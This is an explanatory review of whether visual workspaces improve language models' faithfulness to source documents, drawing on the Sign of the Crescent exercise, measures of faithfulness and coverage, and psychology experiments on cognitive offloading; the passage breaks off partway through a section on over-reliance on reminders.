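# Do visual workspaces make language models more faithful to their sources? What research on human cognitive offloading predicts

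## The question, the terms and one example task

People who must draw a conclusion from a large pile of documents usually lay the material out on a wall, a desk or a screen before they write. They put related items side by side, name the groups, add notes, and write from that arrangement. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually writes its report directly from the documents a user supplies. Some researchers want models to arrange the material first too, and expect their reports to stay closer to the documents as a result.

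A *workspace* is an arrangement of groups, labels, links, highlights and notes that a person or model makes after reading the sources and before writing about them. An analyst can build one and pass it to the model (a human-built workspace), or the model can build its own (a model-built workspace).

The expectation combines three questions. Does a workspace help at all? If it does, does the benefit come from its spatial or visual form, or would a plain list with the same contents work as well? And does the workspace improve faithfulness to the sources? A report can also improve by including more of what matters or by reaching the right answer more often, but neither guarantees that the sources support the rest of the report.

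### The Sign of the Crescent

Much of the work on this proposal uses the same intelligence analysis exercise, *The Sign of the Crescent*. It consists of about 40 short fictional reports from the spring of 2003, from which the analyst must work out who is planning what, when and where. *Jigsaw* (Stasko, Görg and Liu, 2008) describes similar training exercises by Frank Hughes of the Joint Military Intelligence College, in which fabricated reports contain clues to a master plot mixed with parts of unrelated plots.

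*Steering LLM Summarization with Visual Workspaces for Sensemaking* (Tang, Krokos and colleagues, 2024) uses a version with 40 reports, 23 of which are relevant to the solution. Other papers list 41 reports, with 24 or 25 relevant, so results from different papers may be based on slightly different answer keys.

Yousuf, Defelice and colleagues (2024) print the solution in *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents*. A man named Muhammed bin Harazi, who goes by Abdul Ramazi, coordinates three attacks, all planned for 9:00 on 30 April. One group has loaded a radioactive bomb onto the *Holland Queen*, a container ship on its way from Amsterdam to Boston. Three men plan to carry 50 pounds of explosive each onto Amtrak's Train 19 to Atlanta and assemble the bomb on board. The third target is the New York Stock Exchange.

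No single report contains any of these plots. One report records phone calls from an apartment in Queens to the manager of a carpet store in New Jersey about a carpet the caller will collect on 25 April. It becomes evidence only when the analyst connects it with other reports and sees that the manager supplies explosives and that the coordinator has paid him $8,500. *Interactive Discovery of Coordinated Relationship Chains with Maximum Entropy Models* (2015) describes how an imaginary analyst makes such connections. She notices that the name Ramazi appears in three clusters of connected people and places, follows shared locations and phone numbers from there, and finds eight reports that together reveal the train plot. She ties six further reports to the train plot through shared names and the date, and these reveal the Stock Exchange plot.

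Tang and colleagues built a workspace for this task on Miro, an online whiteboard. They grouped the relevant reports by plot and labeled each group, for example "NYSE". They highlighted the names of the main participants, attached notes to the reports that identify the coordinator (one reads "Evidence for that Ramazi is the main coordinator"), and linked reports to form a timeline. They worked from the known solution, so the board shows what an ideal analyst might have produced rather than an actual analyst's work.

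Tang and colleagues gave the model this board as JSON, a text format for nested, labelled lists, rather than as an image. Each group's name appears above the reports that belong to it, and the highlights and notes have their own lists. Converting a layout into a sequence of text in this way is called *serialisation*. The JSON preserves what distances and positions on the board conveyed only as group membership or entries in a list of links, which matters a good deal for the question about visual form.

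### What a model reads and what a person remembers

A language model reads and writes *tokens*. A token is a piece of a word or, in models that accept pictures, a patch of an image. Training on very large amounts of text gives the model an estimate of how likely each possible next token is, given all the tokens so far, and it writes by choosing one token after another. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

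P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The formula also shows how a serialised workspace can affect a model. The workspace adds tokens to the right of the bar, which changes the probability of everything the model writes afterwards.

The *context window* is the amount of text and images a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens. In 2024, Yousuf and colleagues still had to randomly sample the reports in their datasets to stay within some models' limits. That same year, Tang and colleagues put the entire Crescent collection into one prompt for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

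*Chain of thought* is the intermediate steps a model writes out before it gives an answer. The model generates each token based on the earlier ones, so these steps become part of the input for the answer. They may not accurately describe how the model reached it.

*Working memory* is the small, short-lived store in which a person holds information while using it, such as a carried digit in mental arithmetic. The classic estimate of its size was about seven items, and a later, widely used estimate is about four. People can hold more by grouping items, and some who learned to group digits into familiar sequences could repeat as many as 80. The Crescent reports far exceed a person's working memory but fit easily into the context window of a model such as GPT-4o, though the model may not make good use of everything in its window.

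### Sensemaking in two loops

Researchers in human-computer interaction call the work an analyst does on the Crescent reports *sensemaking*, which means finding, organising and connecting scattered information until it supports a conclusion. In *The Cost Structure of Sensemaking*, Russell, Stefik and colleagues (1993) defined it as searching for a representation and encoding data in that representation to answer the questions of a task. They added that people choose and change representations so that the operations of the task take less effort.

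Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, two of the four researchers behind that paper, studied intelligence analysts and in 2005 published the model that most later work adopts. It has two loops. In the *foraging loop*, the analyst searches, filters and reads to narrow a large collection down to a small body of evidence. In the *sensemaking loop*, the analyst arranges that evidence into a *schema*, such as a timeline or a chart of who knows whom, then forms hypotheses and tests them. The analyst can also move from the second loop back to the first. According to *Quoka Atlas of Scholarly Knowledge Production* (2021), making a schema can lead an analyst to re-evaluate the evidence or look for more. For the Crescent, foraging means separating the 23 relevant reports from the rest, and sensemaking means discovering that they make up three plots with one coordinator. A workspace serves both loops, which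 makes its effect harder to test. If a model writes a better report from a workspace, the gain may come from the arrangement, or merely from someone having already removed the irrelevant reports.

Pirolli and Card also explained why a workspace should help people. In a passage that Stasko and colleagues quote, they suggested that analysts could extend their working memory by "offloading information patterns onto external memory", such as a visual display. North, Harden and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *Space to Think as a Common Ground for Human-AI Sensemaking*, arguing that the intermediate tokens a model computes on play the same role as an analyst's spatial arrangement of information. Tang and colleagues, an overlapping group based largely at Virginia Tech, based the procedure described above on this parallel.

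### Faithfulness, coverage and correctness

*Faithfulness to sources* is the degree to which the source documents support each claim in a report. *Coverage* is the share of the relevant facts in the sources that the report includes. As ratios:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the report

coverage = relevant facts reported / relevant facts available

The two have different denominators, so one can rise while the other falls. Suppose a set of documents contains 20 relevant facts, and a model writes one report directly from the documents and another using a workspace.

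| | Without workspace | With workspace |
|---|---|---|
| Claims in the report | 10 | 20 |
| Claims the documents support | 9 | 15 |
| Relevant facts reported, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Faithfulness | 9/10 = 90% | 15/20 = 75% |
| Coverage | 8/20 = 40% | 14/20 = 70% |

The second report is far more informative, and an analyst might well prefer it, but it contains five unsupported claims, compared with one in the first. It is just as easy to make a report more faithful by leaving information out, since a report with a single safe sentence scores 100% for faithfulness and is nearly useless.

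*Correctness* is agreement with a known right answer. Tang and colleagues measure it with a list of 33 points: 12 for naming the right people, 5 for recognising that the attacks form one coordinated action, 5 for the date and hour, 6 for the three places, 3 for the explosives, and 2 for not naming any wrong location. Apart from those last two points, the list has no penalty for invented claims, so a report could earn full marks and still include a dozen statements that no document supports.

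An individual claim can also be correct without being supported by the sources. Yousuf and colleagues point out that the Crescent reports mention reservations on Train 19 and, elsewhere, the word "Crescent", but that readers need outside knowledge to connect the two, namely that Amtrak's Train 19 is known as the Crescent. A model that learned this in training could state it in its report, and the claim would be correct but unsupported.

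Tang and colleagues print a sample report that shows the reverse case, in which GPT-4o dates the attack to 29 April. The same report mentions train reservations for that day, so the date has some basis. But the train has sleeping compartments, and the solution takes the time of the attack from a message about an appointment at 9:00 on 30 April. A lenient checker would find the 29th in the sources and accept the claim, but a strict one would object that the sources give that date for the journey, not the explosion. The case is clearer when a source is itself mistaken. If an informant names the wrong pier, a summary that repeats the statement as fact is fully supported but wrong.

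*Faithfulness of reasoning* is a separate sense of the word, meaning the degree to which an output depends on the intermediate steps shown. If a model sorts the Crescent reports into groups, and moving half the reports into the wrong group leaves its final report unchanged, then the final report didn't depend on the groups, even if the documents support every sentence in it.

### Measuring support

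The most direct way to measure faithfulness is to have human annotators split a report into claims, look for the relevant passages in the sources, and mark each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. The way they split the report affects the result. For example, the sentence "Harazi paid al-Hallak, the carpet-store manager, $8,500 for explosives" contains at least three claims: that a payment took place, how much it was, and what it was for. If the documents establish only the first two, the sentence fails when judged as a whole but scores two out of three when split.

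The purpose of that payment is also the kind of thing the exercise asks an analyst to infer. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, note that with many documents such judgments rarely depend on a single passage, because the evidence may be incomplete, complementary or conflicting. An annotator who requires a single supporting passage for each claim will penalize good inferences as well as fabrications. Someone also has to search the whole collection to establish that a claim has no support anywhere in it.

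Because this is slow, researchers have long looked for automatic substitutes. Xu and colleagues describe how early measures counted the words that a summary shares with a text, while later ones compared meanings, checked whether questions could be answered from the summary, or used models trained to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The simpler measures can fail badly on this kind of material. Yousuf and colleagues scored a model's account of a different exercise, *Atlantic Storm*, with BERTScore, which compares texts through numerical representations of their words. The account scored 0.81 against the *Atlantic Storm* solution, 0.80 against the solution to the Crescent and 0.79 against random text. BERTScore barely separated the right case from the wrong one, so it will not detect an unsupported claim.

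The current practice is to use a language model as the judge. Xu and colleagues' system splits each summary sentence into claims, retrieves passages that may be relevant to them, and gives each claim a verdict, which a person can then check against the highlighted evidence. Benchmarks for grounding, another word for support by given documents, use judges on a larger scale. In Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding, released in 2024, models must write long answers based only on a supplied document, and judge models from three developers decide whether the document supports everything in each answer. The benchmark first disqualifies answers that do not properly address the request, because a model could otherwise score well by writing very little.

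Judges also make errors. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues found that a judge's preference between two answers can depend on which one comes first, and that judges tend to favour longer answers. They also saw signs that some judges favour their own answers. Other errors can arise when a judge checks whether the sources support a claim. A judge trained on text about Train 19 may pass the claim because it is true, even though no document contains it. If retrieval misses the one relevant passage, a well-supported claim looks invented.

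Tang and colleagues also used a judge, GPT-4o, which answered a list of questions about each report and then graded its own answers against the 33 points. GPT-4o had also written the reports. Any bias toward its own prose should raise scores about equally with and without a workspace, so it should affect the comparison little. A bias toward longer reports would be more worrying, because a workspace full of names and notes may well produce them.

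## How external representations help people think: the theory and what it predicts

The expectation that a workspace will help a language model comes from research on people, many of whom were solving puzzles, playing games or cooking rather than writing reports. Psychologists call a list, table, map or diagram an *external representation*, meaning information outside the head in a form that a person can look at or change. An analyst's board is another example. The research explains why external representations save effort and predicts fairly definitely when they will, but it is much less informative about whether the saved effort makes a report more faithful to its sources.

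### The same information at a different price

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, asked why physicists and engineers draw so many diagrams when a diagram may add no information to a verbal description. They called two representations *informationally equivalent* if a reader could construct each from the other, and *computationally equivalent* if any inference that is quick and easy from one is also just as quick and easy from the other. A graph and its table of coordinates contain the same points, but a reader sees the curve's peak at once in the graph and has to search for it in the table.

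In their scheme, a text arranges its elements in a single sequence, while a diagram arranges them by location on a plane. A reader who looks at one place in a diagram finds everything stored there, and an element can have any number of neighbours instead of only the next one in the sequence.

To see how much this matters, they worked through a problem with three pulleys, two weights and several ropes, in which the solver must work out that the second weight is five times as heavy as the first. The solution takes seven steps and uses the same rules of physics whether the problem is written as a list of statements or drawn as a diagram. Using a simple procedure to search the list, they counted 138 inspections. The first step alone takes 25, because its rule applies only if the weight hangs from no other rope, and the solver must go through the whole list to rule that out. On the diagram, the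 solver moves from each part to one connected with it and never has more than two places to try. They got these figures by tracing a procedure by hand, not by timing people, and they assumed that a solver who attends to a location takes in everything there without further effort.

Diagrams also help with recognition. A line that crosses two parallel lines makes eight angles. A verbal problem may not mention them, but anyone who draws the lines can see them. Larkin and Simon thought that people make such inferences by eye "at essentially zero cost", and that in geometry this helps more than the reduction in search. The reasoning itself hardly changes, and their geometry proof takes four inferences whether the problem is given in words or as a diagram.

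Whether two representations are computationally equivalent therefore depends on the reader as well as the representations. A layout could work better than a list for a person but only as well as the list for a reader that processes the two differently. The definitions also imply that a test of visual form must compare versions containing the same information. Comparing Tang and colleagues' Crescent board with the bare reports doesn't meet this standard, because the board includes part of the solution.

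### Actions that make thinking easier

Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied people playing Tetris, a video game in which the player turns and shifts falling shapes to fill rows. Players turned the shapes more often than the final placement required, sometimes before a whole shape had appeared on the screen. Kirsh and Maglio call such a move an *epistemic action*, a physical action whose main function is to make thinking easier by reducing what the person must remember, the number of mental steps or the chance of error. A *pragmatic action* brings the person physically closer to the goal. Players can turn a shape 90 degrees on the screen in as little as a tenth of a second. Turning it mentally takes roughly 0.8 to 1.2 seconds, an estimate based on pilot data from three players.

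Loader (2012), in *The epistemic/pragmatic dichotomy*, objects that epistemic and pragmatic actions overlap so much that the distinction is problematic, and Kirsh and Maglio themselves grant that one action can serve both purposes. This matters for workspaces because an analyst who discards an irrelevant report makes the material easier to think about and also does part of the job, whereas moving one report next to another only makes the pair easier to think about.

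*The Intelligent Use of Space* (Kirsh, 1995) shows that similar arrangements are common in everyday life, with examples from kitchens, workshops and supermarkets. One cook, who had to spread sliced vegetables evenly around an unfamiliar platter, first laid out each vegetable in its own row. She could then see how much of each remained, because people judge length better than area or volume. People who solve jigsaw puzzles sort the pieces by colour and shape, which shortens the search and makes small differences between similar pieces easier to spot. If the groups contain subgroups, search time grows with the logarithm of the number of items instead of the number itself. Finding one of 40 reports would then take at most six two-way choices instead of up to 40 inspections. Kirsh warns, however, that such savings can rarely be measured meaningfully, because people have their own tricks and shortcuts.

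In a later essay, *Thinking with external representations*, Kirsh (2010) considers a person working alone on a problem with a pencil. The drawing adds no information that the person could not, in principle, have worked out without it, but Kirsh argues that it changes how much effort inferences take and, at some point, which ones are possible. Someone assembling a jigsaw in their head may lose the whole structure when they try to add a twenty-first piece, whereas on a table twenty pieces are as stable as ten. He also thinks external representations provide more than extra memory, because people can rearrange, measure and compare things on a table in ways they cannot manage in their heads.

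The psychologists Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert grouped much of this work under the term "cognitive offloading" in their 2016 review *Cognitive Offloading*. They define it as using physical action to reduce the mental demands of a task, such as writing a shopping list or tilting one's head to read a crooked sign. Their account of when people offload is metacognitive, meaning that the choice depends on what people believe about their own thinking. People compare how well they expect their memory and the external aid to work, and they can misjudge either. For example, they may write down things they would have remembered anyway because they underrate their memory, or fail to check the cupboard because they trust last week's list too much.

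### Rules in the head and rules on the table

Other researchers treat the person and the surroundings as a single system and ask which part of a task each one holds. Zhang and Patel (2006), in *Distributed cognition, representation, and affordance*, use the example of multiplying 965 by 273 on paper. The digits and their positions are on the page, the multiplication table and the procedure are in the person's head, and the person has to keep combining the two.

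*Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks* (Zhang and Norman, 1994) applied this idea to the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player follows a few rules to move disks between three poles. The experimenter can state a rule for the player to memorise, or build it into the objects. When the disks sit on poles, only the outermost one can come off, so players don't have to remember to move that one first. In a version with cups of coffee, breaking one of the rules would spill coffee in front of a customer. According to the summary in *External cognition* (Scaife and Rogers, 1996), the fewer rules people had to remember, the easier they found the puzzle.

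A workspace could also enforce rules. If the software rejected any note that did not link to a passage in a source, the analyst would no longer have to remember to look for support. On an ordinary whiteboard, people can write whatever they like.

Scaife and Rogers also discuss *graphical constraining*, an idea they take from Keith Stenning and colleagues. A sentence can leave open relationships that a drawing has to show. "Some C are not B" doesn't specify how the Cs relate to the As, but two circles on paper either overlap or don't. Because the drawing permits fewer readings, the solver has less to work out. But once people have a picture that fits the facts, they are unlikely to construct a different one that fits equally well. Cards on a board raise the same problem. If a phone call might concern either the train or the Stock Exchange, the analyst has to put its card somewhere, and may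 never reconsider after putting it under "Train".

Some evidence suggests that putting an idea on paper can help people see past their first interpretation. Kirsh describes experiments in which people formed mental images of ambiguous figures, such as one that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. None of them found the second reading in their mental image, but all of them found it after drawing the image and looking at what they had drawn. The two findings are compatible because a drawing of the duck-rabbit stays ambiguous, while a card filed under a heading already has an interpretation.

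### Ten facts, shuffled and grouped

Suppose an analyst has ten facts, made up for this example in the style of the Crescent. The table groups the facts by plot and numbers them by their position in a shuffled list.

| Train | Ship | Stock Exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 2. A man in Queens orders a carpet by phone. | 1. A ship leaves Amsterdam for Boston. | 3. A visitor photographs the loading bay. |
| 4. Three men reserve berths on a train. | 5. A docker asks when the ship will arrive. | 6. A courier rents a van near Wall Street. |
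| 7. The carpet seller has bought explosives. | 9. A crate on the ship gives off radiation. | 10. The van's driver has a pass to the bay. |
| 8. One of the three men lives at the Queens address. | | |

The analyst has just read fact 2, the carpet order, and needs fact 7 to see why it matters. Working down the shuffled list, she inspects five facts (3, 4, 5, 6 and 7). In the grouped layout, she stays in the train column and inspects two (4 and 7). Both counts happen to equal the averages. A fact that is equally likely to be in any of nine places takes an average of (1 + 2 + … + 9) / 9 = 5 inspections to find. With three places, the average is (1 + 2 + 3) / 3 = 2.

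To check whether anything else bears on the carpet order, she needs nine inspections with the list but three with the layout, provided she trusts the grouping. The saving also grows with the number of facts an inference combines. Larkin and Simon estimate more roughly that finding any one element means searching half the collection. By that estimate, finding four scattered facts takes 4 × 5 = 20 inspections, while finding four facts at one location takes a single search of 5.

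Suppose someone has put fact 7 in the Stock Exchange column by mistake. The analyst inspects the two facts still beside the carpet order, then the seven in the other columns until she finds it. On average she needs 2 + 4 = 6 inspections, one more than with the shuffled list. If she stops after the train column, she never finds fact 7.

Three lists with headings give the same counts as three columns, as long as the reader can go straight to the right heading. A two-dimensional layout helps when a fact belongs in several places. A payment from the man behind all three plots could sit between the columns, close to each of them, while in a list the writer must repeat it or choose one heading. Grouping the facts also takes work. Whoever put the carpet order under "Train" had already read the other facts and made the connection, so anyone given the finished board is also given some of the conclusions.

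### When a layout does not help

Larkin and Simon acknowledge a limit to their theory. They note that physics teachers complain about students who refuse to draw diagrams, and suggest that the students may be right, because a diagram is largely useless to someone who doesn't know how to make inferences from it. Similarly, someone who doesn't play chess can see which squares of a board are empty without seeing that a line of them forms an open file towards the opponent's side.

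Koedinger and Anderson, whom Scaife and Rogers quote, suggest that people may find it easy to draw inferences from what they see because they have had so much practice, not because seeing is inherently easier. If so, a diagram's advantage would come from the reader's training, and a reader with more practice on text might do better with text. Practice with everyday pictures doesn't seem to be enough for understanding diagrams. Cheng, Lowe and Scaife observe in *Diagrammatic Representations in Cognitive Science* that children and adults alike often have only a superficial understanding of textbook diagrams that combine pictures with arrows and boxes.

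The design matters as much as the reader. Malcolm Bauer and Philip Johnson-Laird gave people difficult logic problems with diagrams that used abstract icons for the possibilities, and the diagrams didn't help. When they redrew the problems as an electrical circuit or a jigsaw, people solved them faster and more accurately than when the problems were in words. Scaife and Rogers suspect that the new diagrams made the problems different and simpler. They use *resemblance fallacy* to mean the assumption that a graphic must help because it resembles the thing it depicts or the image a person forms of it. Researchers might make the same assumption about a board that looks like an analyst's thinking.

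A poor diagram can cause errors. Physics students learn to draw each object separately, with all the forces acting on it, and to read one equation off each drawing. Beginners often draw a force on the wrong object, which makes the equation wrong too. Elaborate layouts also require the reader to know the system behind them. Kirsh cites a study by Mark Lansdale in which people were bad at remembering where icons lay on a screen, and their most common complaint was that the locations had no meaning. Similarly, a colleague who receives an analyst's board may not know why she put each card where she did.

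### Four predictions

Taken together, these accounts yield four predictions about workspaces, each of which depends on a particular property of the person using one.

The *load prediction* is that a workspace helps most when a task exceeds what the reasoner can hold at once. It follows from the difficulty of keeping a jigsaw assembled in the mind, and from the Tower of Hanoi player no longer having to remember the rules. The prediction assumes that the reasoner can hold only a limited amount at once. Ten facts strain a person a little and 40 reports a great deal, so the benefit should grow with the amount of material. For a short task, the benefit may not justify the effort of building the workspace. A reasoner who could hold and use all 40 reports at once would gain nothing from the reduced memory load.

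The *search prediction* is that placing related items together makes them easier to find and connect, so the reasoner misses fewer of them. It applies only to a reasoner who looks through items one after another and for whom each look takes effort. Someone who could compare every pair of reports in a single step would gain nothing from putting two side by side. Because headings work as well as columns in the ten-facts example, evidence for this prediction would show that grouping helps, but not that spatial layout does.

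According to the *guidance prediction*, the form of a workspace affects which evidence and relations the reasoner notices. The spatial version of this prediction assumes that the reasoner can see position, size and closeness at a glance, before reading anything. Kirsh describes supermarket packers who notice the biggest pile of groceries and tend to pack from it next. Layout can also mislead, as in his kitchen example, where vegetables beside a knife and a cutting board look ready to chop and the cook doesn't think of washing them unless the dirt stands out. Headings and word order can also guide a reader, so a text workspace may have a similar effect without any visual layout. Researchers can separate the effects of layout and text only by presenting the same content in both forms, as some have done with models by comparing text and images.

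The *substitution prediction* is that the reasoner consults the workspace instead of the sources, so the workspace's errors and omissions pass into the result. This depends on the reasoner being reluctant to recheck the sources. That reluctance is often sensible. A cook who rewashes every tomato gains nothing from having kept the clean ones apart, and the analyst in the ten-facts example saves six inspections only by not looking in the other columns. But skipping checks also lets errors through. On Risko and Gilbert's account, how far people rely on the board should depend on how much they trust it, which may not match how reliable it is. Experiments in which researchers secretly alter what people have stored test this directly.

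### From less effort to a faithful report

The load and search predictions concern how much a person can work with at once and how many connections they find, which suggests better coverage. None of the four predictions directly concerns faithfulness to sources. Faithfulness could even suffer, because an analyst who connects more facts draws more inferences, and each inference may go beyond the documents.

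The load prediction applies to faithfulness only if unsupported claims arise because the writer loses track of what the sources contain and guesses. That is plausible for a tired analyst near the end of a pile of reports. But a writer may also add a claim from outside knowledge, such as the name of Amtrak's Train 19, even when the load is light.

The search prediction is missing the premise that writers look for support before they commit to a claim and drop the claim if they find none. Making searching easier helps only people who check.

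The guidance prediction holds only if the workspace draws attention to evidence, not only to names and themes. A board with a large heading and no link from each note to its source report might steer the writer towards a good story. The software's rule against notes without a source would counter this, at least in the notes, but the writer could still add unsupported claims to the report itself.

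Substitution comes closest to a prediction about faithfulness, but its direction depends on the quality of the workspace. Let *b* be the share of the report's claims that come from the workspace, *w* the share of those that the sources support, and *d* the share of the remaining claims that the sources support. Then

faithfulness = *b* × *w* + (1 − *b*) × *d*

Suppose the sources support 90% of the claims in a report written directly from them. With a workspace, the writer takes 80% of the claims from the workspace and the rest directly from the sources, which still support 90% of those. If the sources support 95% of the claims taken from the workspace, the report's faithfulness rises to 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 94%. If they support only 75%, it falls to 78%. A workspace therefore improves faithfulness only if its contents are more faithful than the report the writer would have produced without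 it. The writer must also carry those contents over accurately, since combining two well-supported notes can produce a sentence that neither of them supports.

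## Experiments on people who store information outside their heads

Most experiments on cognitive offloading use letters, words or simple tasks on a screen. The material is artificial, but it lets psychologists measure how much an external store helps and what happens when someone tampers with it or takes it away.

### How much writing things down helps

Chiappe, Vu and Tornquist (2025), in *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments*, had 158 students listen to sets of two to ten letters, one letter per second, and then type them in order. The students could write the letters on paper as they heard them in the first 30 trials, but had to rely on memory in the next 30.

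| Letters in the set | Accuracy, writing allowed | Accuracy, memory only | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 97% | +2 |
| 4 | 91% | 92% | −1 |
| 6 | 85% | 35% | +50 |
| 8 | 80% | 7% | +73 |
| 10 | 68% | 1% | +67 |

This fits the load prediction, though the benefit seems to jump rather than grow steadily with load. Paper made almost no difference for up to four letters, roughly the limit of working memory, and a very large difference for six or more. Psychologists usually call a Cohen's *d* of 0.8 large. Here *d*, the average difference divided by how much that difference varied between people, was 1.68 for six letters, 2.70 for eight and 2.54 for ten.

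Writing was optional, and students wrote down only about a quarter of the two-letter sets but nearly all of the ten-letter ones, so the top rows of the table partly reflect students choosing not to write. The memory-only trials also always came last, when the students were more tired and, by their own ratings, less motivated. That can't explain much of the gap, because they still scored 92% on four letters in those trials. The scores near zero suggest that one wrong letter made a whole set count as wrong, in which case the students remembered more than the scores imply.

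Reminders have a similarly large effect. In a task used in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (Ngai and Gilbert, 2026), people drag numbered circles in order to the bottom of a box. Occasionally, a new circle appears in colour for two seconds to show that it must go to the edge of that colour when its turn comes. People can remember this, or they can immediately move the circle next to that edge as a reminder. In the first experiment, participants without special training placed 65% of these circles correctly from memory and 97% with reminders. (Ngai and Gilbert excluded people who did badly even with reminders, which makes reminders look slightly more effective.) Reminders also help outside the laboratory. In *Between Alarms and Scheduling* (2026), people who had to email a researcher 48 hours later did so more reliably if they had set a reminder or scheduled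 the message in advance.

An analyst has to combine information as well as store it, unlike participants who only had to remember letters or circles. Florean, Stragà and colleagues (2026) came closer to this in *Get the unbalance right*, where they asked 137 participants, mostly women in their early twenties, to plan routes on paper maps. Each route had to pass through eight locations, obey two rules about their order and ignore ten other locations. Participants with a pen used it to mark the locations and rules on the map and to keep track of their plan. Those who had practised with the pen and then lost it needed about 70 seconds more per map, and their routes went from roughly 10% longer than the best known route to 17% longer. Those who gained a pen after practising without one saved only 30 seconds, and their routes improved little. This asymmetry in time disappeared among people with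 good spatial working memory, which again fits the load prediction.

Florean and colleagues think the pen changes how people plan, because on a marked map they can see a rough route at once instead of having to remember where the locations are and plan piece by piece. They also describe an experiment by Wiener and colleagues that comes closer to isolating the effect of visual form. People had to walk the shortest path between certain boxes on the floor of a room. Some saw markers on the right boxes, while others had a list of the same boxes. When there were many boxes, the people with markers found shorter paths. However, finding a path is a spatial problem, unlike most decisions about whether a document supports a claim.

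An analyst's board never holds everything in the documents, so it also matters whether a partial record helps the analyst recall the rest. In *Take a load off* (Richmond, Kearley and colleagues, 2023), 76 students studied 18 drug interactions, such as "Norvasc + Antivert = bloating", and then filled in a missing part of each. They got 26% right from memory, 67% when they could save half of the interactions in full, and 47% when they could save only two of the three parts.

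The saved parts seem to have helped the students only with the questions they covered, not with remembering the rest. Saving two parts of nine interactions supplies the answers to about six of the 18 questions. If the students got those six right and answered the other twelve at their unaided rate of 26%, they would score (6 + 12 × 0.26) / 18 = 51%, slightly more than the 47% they actually scored.

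### An inserted word

In *Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation*, Risko, Kelly and colleagues (2019) secretly changed what people had stored to test the substitution prediction that errors in a store pass into the result.

In Experiment 1, 72 students heard lists of about 20 unrelated words, one word every four seconds, and typed each word into a text file. After each list, the experimenter switched off the screen while the students counted backwards by sevens for 30 seconds. The students then copied the words from the file onto paper and rated, from 0% to 100%, how confident they were that they had heard each one. The experimenter left the first three lists unchanged. While the students were counting after the fourth, the experimenter typed an extra word into the file, at the top for half the students and in the middle for the rest.

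All 72 students copied the extra word. They could do so without believing it belonged there, since writing down a doubtful word carried no penalty, and 19 gave it a confidence of 0%. But 86% rated it more likely than not to be genuine when it was in the middle of the list, and 47% did so when it came first. Average confidence in the word was 79% in the middle and 46% at the top, compared with 89% for genuine words. Students were also less sure of genuine words at the top of a list, which accounts for some of the gap between the two positions. The experimenters then told them that the last list might contain an added word and asked them to pick it out. Only 28% succeeded when the word was in the middle and 53% when it was at the top, though guessing would have succeeded about 5% of the time.

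Experiment 2 tested whether people would also remember the false entry. Forty students went through the same procedure, always with the extra word in the middle. All of them copied it, but with an average confidence of only 50%, compared with 79% for the same position in Experiment 1. Risko and colleagues point out that such estimates are noisy because each person supplies just one altered list. The researchers then took the file away and gave the students a surprise test. Sixty per cent of the students said that the inserted word had been on the last list. Students said the same of 66% of the words that had been on it, 40% of the words from the list before and 2.5% of entirely new words.

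In Experiment 3, 120 students judged the words one at a time with their file at hand, which removed the doubt about what copying means. They accepted the inserted word 78% of the time and genuine words 98% of the time, and the inserted word's position no longer made a difference. Later, without the file, they accepted the inserted word 48% of the time, genuine words 70% of the time, and new words 4% of the time.

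The students could not replay the recording, so they could only choose between the file and their own memory. After three accurate lists, it was reasonable to trust the file. An analyst, by contrast, can reopen a report. The experiments show that people trust stored information over a weak memory, but they don't show that people would skip a check they could easily make.

In another task, people copy a coloured pattern and can open a window to see the original as often as they like. When Grinschgl, Papenmeier and Meyerhoff (2021), in *Consequences of cognitive offloading*, made people wait each time they opened the window, they looked less often and, as Chiappe and colleagues report, did worse at the task. If a short wait discourages people from looking, readers should check sources more often when a board's notes link directly to the source passages than when they have to search a folder.

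The words in the lists were also unrelated to each other, so their meanings didn't help people spot the inserted word. Risko and colleagues suspect that people would notice "apple" in a list of words about sleep but miss "sleep" itself. Similarly, an analyst using a Crescent board would probably notice a note about the wrong country sooner than a plausible but false link between two suspects.

### What people stop remembering

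People who store information externally tend to put less effort into learning it. *The effect of learning strategies on offloading decisions in response recall* (2025) describes an experiment in which Kelly and Risko found that people spent much less time studying word lists when they expected to have them at the test. *Let it go* (2026) calls this substitutive offloading, because the store replaces the memory instead of duplicating it. In the pattern-copying task, too, people who looked more often at the original worked faster but remembered less of it afterwards.

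Forgetting individual facts may not matter much to an analyst who still has the board, but forgetting how they are related could matter more, since she might no longer know which parts of the board to look at together. Lu and colleagues had found that memory for such relations survives offloading, but Magen and Tomer-Offen (2025), in *Reduced relational and item-specific processing in cognitive offloading*, found that it does not.

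In two experiments with 40 students each, the students typed out 48 words, six from each of eight categories, in random order. Half knew that they would not have the list at the test. The others expected to have it, as they had with two earlier lists, but did not get it. The students who had counted on the list recalled fewer words and also fewer of the categories (*d* = 1.85 and 1.81). They were also less likely to recall words from the same category together (*d* = 1.04 and 1.40). In the first experiment, they recognised 68% of the words and wrongly accepted 20% of new words, compared with 85% and 11% for the students who had known they would not have the list.

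Magen and Tomer-Offen suggest that the results differ because Lu and colleagues used lists of 10 to 15 words on a single theme, which is easy to notice. The Crescent, with three plots scattered among irrelevant reports, is more like the mixed list Magen and Tomer-Offen used. They recommend recording relations in the store itself, for example by sorting a shopping list into categories, though they didn't test whether this helps. Their students typed the words in the order they saw them, whereas someone who sorts notes into groups has to think about how the notes are related and may remember the relations better as a result.

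### Relying on the store too much

Ngai and Gilbert studied whether people use reminders more than they should. In their task a correct response from memory earns ten points, and one made with a reminder earns between two and nine. The best choice depends on how well the person does each way:

break-even value = 10 × accuracy from memory / accuracy with reminders

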